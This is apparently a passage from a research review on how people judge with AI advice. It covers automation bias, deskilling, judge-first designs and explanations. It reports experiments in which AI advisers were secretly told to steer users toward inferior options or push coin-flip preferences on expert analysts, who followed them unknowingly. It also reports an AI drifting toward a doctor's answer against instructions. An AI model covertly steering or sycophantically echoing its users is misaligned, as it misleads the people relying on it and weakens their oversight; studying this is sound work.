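Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the most accurate choice if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. Some evidence for this comes from seven clinical case studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed. In three, clinicians with an AI were more accurate than either alone, and the unaided clinicians were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the unaided clinicians, and clinicians who kept their own answer when the AI disagreed were wrong more often than right.

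Agarwal and colleagues tested this more directly in the fact-checking study by replacing GPT-4o's estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, and recalculating the best policy. They assumed that people would respond to any given probability as they had in 2024. The figures below come from a sample of 5,000 statements, so those for GPT-4o differ slightly from the earlier ones.

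| AI | AI alone | People decide every case with AI | Best mix | Cases left to people in the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no web search | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With the newest system, the best policy still gives people 139 of every 1,000 statements to judge, but they have only a small advantage on most of these. They would avoid three or four errors, or one for roughly every 40 judgements, compared with one for about every 19 with GPT-4o. An organisation that counts the cost of people's time could reasonably automate everything. With GPT-4o, people who saw the AI's estimates and made every decision themselves did slightly better than the AI alone, but with GPT-5.6 Sol and web search they would do 3.4 points worse.

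These results support the claim for this task, but the claim assumes that human skill is fixed, that people have no private information, that the system optimizes for the right objective and that conditions are stable.

Of these, human skill is the easiest to question. The participants were members of the public who spent about 47 seconds on each statement. Professional fact-checkers might have a higher V(x), so fewer cases would be automated. People may also learn when to trust an AI, as the experiments with feedback suggested. If they learned to allow for shared evidence, they would raise the point at which automation becomes more accurate in Amin and colleagues' model. But learning may not help much, since even an ideal evaluator barely improved on the strongest AI in the example with 60% overlap.

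An evaluator's private information could prevent automation from becoming more accurate than assistance, however good the AI becomes. In Amin and colleagues' model, the AI improves by using more of the information it can reach, which leaves the overlap with the evaluator's information roughly constant. With a 20% overlap, automation is more accurate only when the AI's precision exceeds 3.11. If all the information available to the AI has a precision of just 2, the AI can never reach that threshold. At a precision of 2, the AI alone would have an error of 0.333, compared with 0.300 for an evaluator who used it, even with double counting. A doctor who sees that a patient is struggling to breathe, or an employer who has worked with an applicant, may have such private information.

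Private information also makes it harder to choose whether the person or the AI should decide. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system that assigns cases must be able to identify where each is better, which it may fail to do when the person relies on something it can't observe. For example, the system might learn that a doctor is right about 80% of patients with a certain record, but not that the doctor has noticed something decisive about one of them. It can then assign that patient's case to the AI when the doctor would have judged it better.

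An AI can gain access to information that was once private to people. Web search raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by six points, and involving people then added only about 0.3 points instead of 0.7. People's earlier advantage may have come partly from being able to look things up when GPT-4o couldn't. New sensors or records could also give an AI access to what only a doctor can see now. This might increase the overlap between what the doctor and the AI know, but it could also reduce it if the new data include things the doctor doesn't know.

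The objective matters because an AI can be better at predicting the recorded answer without being better at the task. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that small sample is typical, the model's real error rate is closer to 5% than 14%, which would strengthen the case for automation here. But a flawed objective can also favour the AI unfairly. An AI that predicts reoffending will look better than the Virginia judges who were lenient to young defendants, even if the judges intended to be lenient.

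The rule also counts every error equally. Suppose missing an illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm. At x = 0.3, an AI that maximised correct answers would clear the patient, with an expected harm of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7. Flagging the patient would have an expected harm of only 0.7. The organisation should therefore automate the flag unless the expected harm from a person's decision is below 0.7. Agarwal and colleagues' method can account for this because V(x) can measure any outcome that the organisation records, but someone still has to decide how bad each error is.

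Finally, an estimate of V(x) reflects the period in which the organisation collected the data. If applicants start writing their proposals with AI, or a hospital buys a new scanner, predictions that the AI makes with 90% confidence may be right only 75% of the time. The organisation can recalibrate the AI if the change is slow and the organisation keeps finding out the correct answers. But once it automates a group of cases, it no longer learns how its evaluators would have judged them. It could then fail to notice that the evaluators have become the better choice, unless it keeps sending them a random sample of the cases that the AI would otherwise decide.

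## Why do evaluators follow bad advice and reject good advice?

Seeing an AI's output would never make an ideal evaluator less accurate, so a real evaluator who becomes less accurate must be rejecting good advice, accepting bad advice, or both. Evaluators often reject good advice because they give the AI too little weight, which is called under-response. Accepting bad advice is called automation bias if the evaluator has evidence showing that the advice is wrong. The same person can easily show both under-response and automation bias, even though they sound like opposites.

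Suppose a recruiter disagrees with an AI about 100 applicants with ordinary careers and 100 with unusual ones. The AI is right about 90 of the first group but only 30 of the second, or 60% overall. The recruiter doesn't know that the AI is worse at judging unusual careers, and sides with it 60% of the time in both groups, whether it is right or wrong. The recruiter's overall reliance matches the AI's overall accuracy, but they reject good advice 48 times and accept bad advice 48 times. Always following the AI would reduce the 96 errors to 80. Following it on ordinary careers and overriding it on unusual ones would reduce them to 40. The recruiter would therefore gain more from learning when to trust the AI than from trusting it more overall.

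### Too much faith in one's own evidence

People know the reasons for their own opinions but often see only an adviser's conclusion. Yaniv and Kleinberger, in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), used this difference to explain why people discount advice from others, and the explanation applies equally to a bare score from an AI. Participants in the fact-checking experiment also overrated their own knowledge.

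This mistake can cancel the benefit of combining human and AI estimates. Suppose an adjuster's estimates have an error variance of 100, an AI's have a variance of 25, and the errors are independent. The best weighted average gives the AI 80% of the weight and has an expected squared error of 20, compared with 25 for the AI alone. But an adjuster who believes they are as accurate as the AI will give it only half the weight. The expected squared error is then about 31, which is better than the adjuster's 100 but worse than using the AI alone.

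Two of the economists behind the fact-checking experiment had earlier looked for the same mistake in professionals. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without contextual information such as the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. They did better when the AI was confident and worse when it was uncertain. The clinical history did make them more accurate, so they could use new evidence when it came in a familiar form.

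Agarwal and colleagues traced the missing gain to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. The second error is correlation neglect, the double counting described earlier. An August 2026 version of the paper reports the same two errors.

Double counting and giving the AI too little weight can cancel out or add up, depending on whether the radiologist and the AI agree. Suppose a disease is as likely as not before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist's own reading puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1, and the AI puts them at 9 to 1. The AI's odds are correct, because it has used everything the radiologist saw and more. A radiologist who double counts multiplies the two and gets 36 to 1. One who also gives the AI half the weight it deserves (on a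 log scale) treats its 9 to 1 as 3 to 1 and gets 12 to 1, much closer to the correct odds.

| AI's odds | Correct probability of disease | Radiologist who double counts | Radiologist who double counts and underweights the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 for disease | 90% | 97% | 92% |
| 9 to 1 against disease | 10% | 31% | 57% |

When the radiologist and the AI agree, underweighting the AI almost makes up for the double counting. When they disagree, both errors push the radiologist towards their own first reading, and they diagnose a disease that is probably absent. Double counting can also lead a radiologist to accept bad advice if the same harmless shadow misleads both the radiologist and the AI.

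Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should assign most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. That advice depends on how radiologists respond to predictions they have little experience using. The experiment used past cases, and the answers did not affect any patient's care.

### Less effort with a better AI

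The radiologists examined the evidence but weighed it badly. Evaluators can also stop examining the evidence themselves, and they have more reason to stop when the AI is more accurate.

Suppose a recruiter can spend two minutes checking each of an AI's recommendations, which catches 80% of its errors and never overturns a correct one. The recruiter thinks catching an error is worth ten minutes of work. If the AI is wrong 30% of the time, an average check is worth 0.30 × 0.80 × 10 = 2.4 minutes, so the recruiter checks and together they are right 94% of the time. If the AI is wrong only 10% of the time, a check is worth 0.8 minutes, so the recruiter accepts everything and 90% of the decisions are right. The more accurate AI therefore leads to worse decisions, and it would have to be right more than 94% of the time by itself to beat the less accurate AI with checking.

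The recruiter is acting rationally, since the checks take more time than they are worth to the recruiter. But a bad hire usually hurts the employer more than the recruiter. If the employer values a caught error at 30 minutes, checking the better AI is worth 2.4 minutes, so the employer would want it done.

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) developed a formal model of this trade-off and tested it in a pre-registered field experiment. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés. A random subset of the recruiters received recommendations from an AI, and the quality of those recommendations varied. Recruiters with the stronger AI assessed applicants less accurately than those with the weaker one. They spent less time on each résumé and were more likely to select the candidate the AI recommended. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. According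 to Big Think, recruiters with the weaker AI also got better at working with it over time, while those with the stronger AI did not.

This result supports only limited conclusions. A recruiter who accepts every recommendation is exactly as accurate as the AI, so if the recruiters had stopped thinking completely, those with the better AI would have done better. Either the recruiters with the weaker AI corrected enough of its errors to overtake the stronger AI, or the recruiters with the stronger AI sometimes overrode it and were often wrong. In the second case, the employer would have done better using the stronger AI alone. Collins (2024) raises this possibility in *Human-AI collaboration*, asking whether it might be better for the human to be asleep at the wheel. The task was also narrower than real recruiting, which involves judging many qualities. These recruiters judged applicants' mathematical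 ability, and the right answers came from an international test of adult skills.

People may check less for the same reason when the AI does most of the work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent, a system that carries out many steps without further instruction, on a data-science test that a large American company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent had produced, and finished less of it as a result. The study can't show that delegating caused the invalid solutions, because it had only 20 participants and they chose how much to delegate. But a manager who measured only how much each person finished would have favoured the people whose work was more likely to be wrong.

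### Trained physicians and flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether physicians show automation bias even after training in how AI fails. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients, and could consult their usual reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), though they didn't have to use the AI. A randomly chosen half received error-free recommendations. The other half received recommendations with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases.

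Physicians offered error-free advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered partly flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval about 7 to 21). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the estimate includes some physicians who never saw the errors. The effect on those who did was presumably larger.

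However, the trial had no group working without AI, so the 14-point difference could reflect good advice raising one group's scores, bad advice lowering the other's, or both. If unaided physicians would have scored 73%, the flawed recommendations did no net harm. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced automation bias without removing it. The trial does show that after 20 hours of training, physicians' results depended heavily on whether the AI was right. The same researchers have since tested a behavioural nudge in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a trial with 72 physicians.

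Skill at the task doesn't reliably protect people either. An article in The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professional readers interpreted mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software. A reader who normally searches the whole image may search the unmarked areas less carefully once software appears to have covered them. Six readers are too few to show how common this decline is, but it wouldn't have been visible in an average over all 50.

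Evaluators often don't notice that advice has misled them. *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated four options for an everyday decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI. The researchers had secretly told some of the AI advisers to promote an inferior option. This increased the share of people who preferred an inferior option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 87% of participants with one kind of misleading adviser and 79% with the other still called it helpful, compared with 97.5% of those with the neutral adviser. Asking evaluators whether their decision aid is useful would therefore reveal very little about whether it misleads them. The participants were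 making personal choices and had no professional duty to check the advice, so they may have been easier to mislead than a physician or a recruiter.

### A preference set by coin flip

Every task in these experiments had a right answer, so the researchers could call some advice bad. Many judgements have more than one defensible answer, and an AI can then determine the outcome without leading anyone into error. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an expert who delegates work to an AI agent still makes the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (2026). Joren and Tamkin work at Anthropic, which makes the agent used in the trial.

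In the study, 50 analysts, all experienced in estimating cause and effect from data, evaluated an advisory service for farms. The client was a fictional farming cooperative whose board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all its farms or close it. The board would extend it only if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. Each analyst worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, and then submitted an estimate, a margin of error and a recommendation.

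The analysts had to make four decisions along the way. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between farms | Compare how farms changed over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Farms enrolled in the service |
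| How to weight farms | Count every farm equally | Count farms by how much they produce |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row, but the choice may decide the recommendation. Suppose the service raises output by 10% on a farm that grows 10 tonnes and by 1% on a farm that grows 90. The average gain per farm is 5.5%, which is above the board's threshold, but the gain weighted by production is 1.9%, which is below it. Both figures are correct, the first for a typical farm and the second for the cooperative as a whole.

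For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and another did the same for the final recommendation. The agent received its preferences in hidden instructions, which required it to argue for its side honestly, never falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. None of the analysts knew or guessed that the agent had been assigned a preference.

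On the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, because an analyst who ignored the agent would still match a coin flip half the time. If the agent settled 72 of every 100 decisions and the analysts settled the other 28 independently, they would match the coin on 72 + 14 = 86. This is why Herdağdelen and colleagues report the effect of the coin flip as 72 percentage points. They had registered four estimates in their plan for the analysis:

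| Outcome | Effect of the agent's preference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Option chosen on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Switching away from a side already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |

The analysts seem to have guarded the final recommendation better than the steps leading to it, since the coin flip for the recommendation had no statistically significant effect. But the earlier coin flips had already strongly influenced what they recommended. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. A manager who reads only the conclusion, or an expert who thinks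 hard only about the conclusion, may therefore miss the agent's influence on the earlier steps.

Few analysts described this influence afterwards. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they were not confused about what they had done. Those who had always sided with the agent were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

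Part of the explanation is probably anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1974 by spinning a rigged wheel of fortune and then asking people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Anchoring also affects experts. In another study that The Transmitter describes, researchers gave estate agents listings with altered asking prices. The altered prices influenced the agents as much as they did students, although the agents mostly denied it while the students admitted it.

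On 77% of the decisions in the coin-flip trial, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side. Many analysts probably had no opinion at that point, so they may have anchored on the agent's view. But anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because analysts also switched after taking a side. They did so 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, compared with about 7% when it agreed. Those who switched to the agent's side must have found its arguments persuasive or thought it easier to go along.

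The analysts would mostly have accepted the opposite arguments if the coin had landed the other way. That is a problem even though the agent's arguments were honest and being persuaded by a good argument isn't a fault. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and on 39% of the decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. An evaluator who hears only the case for one side can find it convincing without learning whether the other case is equally good.

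Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that research on overreliance normally assumes a right answer, since it counts how often people accept wrong recommendations or override correct ones. By that standard, the analysts' choices were not automation bias, and a reviewer checking them for mistakes would find none. But the cooperative had paid for an expert's judgement on questions that only judgement could settle, and it mostly got the answer of a coin flip instead.

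In ordinary use, nobody randomly assigns the agent a side, but it still tends to favor certain options. When no side was assigned, it chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. Ten teams using it separately might therefore produce nearly identical analyses, and a client could easily mistake their agreement for ten independent confirmations. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that the researchers warned of this false consensus. Panelists who all see the same AI score can share an error in the same way, but here no later outcome would reveal the error.

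Refusing the agent's help would have been worse in other ways. IT之家 also reports that, in the paper's comparison, serious flaws in method or code affected 55% of analyses done without the agent and 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. All 50 analysts in the trial had the agent, so this comparison was not randomized, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the gap is very large. A client should usually prefer a sound analysis whose judgement calls came from the agent to one with a serious flaw.

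The trial probably exaggerates how much agents sway experts in their own field. The researchers told the agent to take a side, the analysts knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The analysts did only one task, with artificial data. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But neither research experience nor self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence, so there is little reason to expect more senior analysts would have resisted it.

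### Losing the skill to disagree

To resist bad advice, an evaluator must be able to do the task without it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation threatens that ability. Designers automate a process because they regard human operators as unreliable, but they still leave the operators the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operators must also monitor the machine and take over when it fails, so they face the most difficult situations with skills they rarely practise. Monitoring is difficult too, because even motivated people lose concentration after about half an hour if almost nothing happens.

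Bainbridge observed that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, which the next generation won't have. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. The argument fits AI-assisted evaluation well. Checking an AI's readings gives a radiologist practice at checking rather than at reading scans unaided, and a radiologist who has never read thousands of scans unaided may not recognise a tumour the AI missed.

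The best-known evidence from medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some growths, called adenomas, can become cancerous, and a common measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI for spotting growths in late 2021. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. After adjustment for factors such as the patient's age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower.

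The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have changed. Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 once those done with the AI are included, and busier doctors may find fewer growths. Doctors using the AI also found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials have generally found that such AI raises detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or working conditions may have been worse. If so, part of the fall in unaided detection would have happened anyway.

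It is also unclear whether the doctors lost any skill. All 19 had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may have got used to the AI prompting them and searched less actively when it was off, in which case the problem was effort or habit and might disappear quickly. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year or more, test all of them without it, and then test them again later to see whether any loss was permanent.

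Later studies give stronger evidence that AI can keep people from learning a skill than that it makes them lose one they already have. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the other group, and had not finished the task significantly faster. Some AI users still learned a good deal, mainly by asking the assistant to explain ideas as well as write code. The experiment covered one short task, and evaluating people or proposals differs from programming. But the result supports Bainbridge's concern about the next generation, because new evaluators who start with an AI may never develop the judgement their experienced colleagues have.

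Declining skill can increase both kinds of mistake. An evaluator who can no longer do the task well will notice fewer of the AI's errors. If their confidence doesn't fall with their skill, they will also keep overriding the AI, and more of those overrides will be wrong.

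## Which ways of presenting and dividing the work improve judgement?

Designers have tried to help evaluators handle an AI's advice by changing when they see it, what comes with it and which cases they judge. Most of these changes make evaluators either more or less likely to follow the advice. Following it more often helps when the advice is right and does harm when it is wrong, and following it less often does the reverse.

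Suppose the AI is wrong in a share e of cases. If a feature that encourages scepticism raises evaluators' accuracy by g points on those cases and lowers it by d points on the others, it improves accuracy overall only if

e × g > (1 − e) × d.

For example, a warning might raise accuracy by 30 percentage points where the AI is wrong and lower it by 4 where the AI is right. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, the warning adds 6 correct decisions per 100 cases and removes 3.2. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, it adds 3 and removes 3.6. An experiment that measures only how well people resist bad advice can therefore make a harmful feature look useful.

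### Who judges first

An evaluator who sees the AI's answer first may anchor on it, so people often propose that the evaluator judge first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. Seventy American doctors, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, then gave a final diagnosis and the next steps.

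The doctors used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. It analysed the case itself, set out where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, with ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed, and could then revise.

| Who judged | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
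| Doctors first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctors | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Everett and colleagues' abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which matches the AI's median score of 89.5%. The AI's mean score was 87%, which is the right figure to compare with the doctors' means. That mean is based on only 30 of the AI's answers, and the AI's lead over the assisted doctors was not statistically significant.

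The difference between the two orders could also be due to chance (95% interval −1.7 to +7.6 points), and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient's care, doctors who saw the AI's advice first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The AI did better than unaided doctors, so anchoring on its advice would usually have moved them toward the right answer. Nobody planted errors in that advice, so the trial provides little evidence about anchoring on a bad answer.

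The 75% in the table is the judge-first group's score for their initial answers. When these doctors revised their answers, their final diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 cases and got worse in 12. Some of that improvement may have come from taking a second look rather than from the AI.

The structured comparison of the two analyses may matter more than their order. In an earlier trial with the same cases, doctors who used an ordinary chatbot did no better than doctors without one. Everett and colleagues credit their design for the different result, although experience may explain part of it. In the earlier trial, 32% of the doctors were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 8% in the new one.

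Having the doctor judge first also had an unexpected drawback, because the AI's answers moved towards the doctor's. In a random sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first, and 48% of the time when it had already seen the doctor's diagnoses, even though the researchers had told it to disregard them.

An AI that shifts its answer towards the evaluator's is less useful as a second opinion. Suppose a doctor and an AI each estimate a number, with independent errors whose variances are 100 and 64. The average of their estimates has an expected squared error of 41. If the AI first moves halfway towards the doctor's estimate, the average has an expected squared error of about 60. The two estimates are also half as far apart, so the doctor may feel more confident in a worse answer. An organisation can prevent this by running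 the AI before anyone enters the evaluator's answer, and hiding the AI's result until the evaluator has committed to an answer.

### Making people commit or pause

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people at the moment of decision so that they think more carefully. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to safety-critical work such as medicine and aviation, where it takes the form of checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

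Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the effect of delaying an AI's suggestion on 199 online workers. For each photograph of a meal, the workers had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button. The table shows how often workers picked the right ingredient to remove.

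| Meals | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing helped people resist bad advice, although they still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people without an AI. It did not make them significantly more accurate overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a 19-point gain on those meals should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. Overall accuracy rose by only 1 point, which implies that forcing lowered accuracy by about 5 points on the meals the AI got right. At those rates, forcing would improve overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. That threshold is rough, since the one-point difference could be due to chance, but many organisations now use AI systems that are wrong less often.

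The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer an initial answer to a 30-second wait. People resisted bad advice best with the designs they tended to dislike and distrust. Forcing also helped some people more than others. On the meals the AI got wrong, it raised the share of fully correct swaps from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

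*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, reports a less encouraging experiment. According to Neely (2026) in *A human in the loop is not a control*, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Every AI answer in the last stage was wrong, so the physicians were overriding the AI more often than not. Yet only six of the 48 volunteered that it had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

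Some of the physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's. This did not improve their performance, and in the last stage they scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's view first. There were so few participants that much of this gap may be due to chance. The last stage was also very artificial, because the researchers deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard with what they saw. In addition, 38% of the participants were still in training.

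The results may differ because committing to an answer first helps only people whose own answer is fairly good. On the meals the AI got wrong, unaided workers found the right ingredient about half the time, so workers who answered first would often have had a correct answer to keep. A physician who can't recognise a heart murmur gains nothing by guessing before seeing the AI's answer. In all three experiments, judging first made people no more accurate overall than seeing the AI's answer immediately.

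A better reason to ask for an initial answer is that it creates a record. An organisation that stores the evaluator's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision can find out how often each was right and whether evaluators change their minds for the better. Without the first answer, it can't tell whether an evaluator reached the same answer as the AI independently or accepted its advice.

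### Explanations

Explanations are meant to show evaluators when the AI's reasoning is faulty, but in early experiments they may have helped only by making people follow the AI. People given an explained recommendation did better than people working alone. However, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone would have done better still in the recent experiments they tabulated.

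Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate: judging whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence achieved complementarity, scoring 89%. Those who also saw an explanation scored 88%. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, which offset the gains when it was right.

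The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people did about 5% better with an explanation than without. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily see most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews and so learned to rely on it less. The team also tried an adaptive explanation, which argued for both answers when the AI was unsure. People then followed the AI less in the doubtful cases but were not significantly more accurate, perhaps because knowing that the AI may be wrong does not tell them the right answer.

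Language models can now write a full argument for each recommendation, but results on whether such explanations help still conflict, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. In the MIT Solve experiment, screeners who saw the AI's rationales agreed with it more than those who saw only its verdict, but they were no more accurate. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* offers a reason. People who saw only a prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations raised their reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

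The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with either no AI or one of three kinds of GPT-4 output.

| GPT-4's output | Radiologists' gain over no AI | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | +5.0 points (−1.8 to +11.8) | 75% |
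| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | +2.5 (−4.0 to +9.0) | 65% for its first choice |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than a diagnosis. Part of this gain probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned in steps. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three of GPT-4's outputs were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. But that comparison leaves out many cases where the format could have mattered, so the format itself may still have helped.

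GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning didn't make radiologists more likely to adopt its wrong diagnoses. When GPT-4 was wrong, they adopted its diagnosis about 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time without it. When GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses and its first choice was wrong, radiologists adopted that choice in 63% to 80% of cases, even though doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early.

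Explanations also helped in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used law school admission questions. People scored 72.5% with an explanation from a language model and 48.5% with its answer alone, while the model scored 60%. Bansal and colleagues found no gain from explanations on the same kind of question. Their explanations were at most two sentences long, and a researcher had written the best argument they could for the wrong answers. A language model's longer explanation for a wrong answer may contain a step that a reader can see is false.

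Explanations seem to help when evaluators can easily check them for themselves. A radiologist can look for the shadow that the AI describes, and a reader can test each step of a logical argument. An MIT Solve screener had no comparable way to check whether a proposal deserved a reviewer's time. Even in radiology, the check can fail. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a 2026 review article, cites a randomised study in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9 to 11 points, and explanations did not reduce the harm.

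### Warnings and nudges

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reviews research showing that explanations tend to raise reliance on language models, while statements of uncertainty can lower it. A general warning that AI makes mistakes lowers reliance on good and bad advice alike, so a warning would be more useful if it appeared mainly when the advice is wrong.

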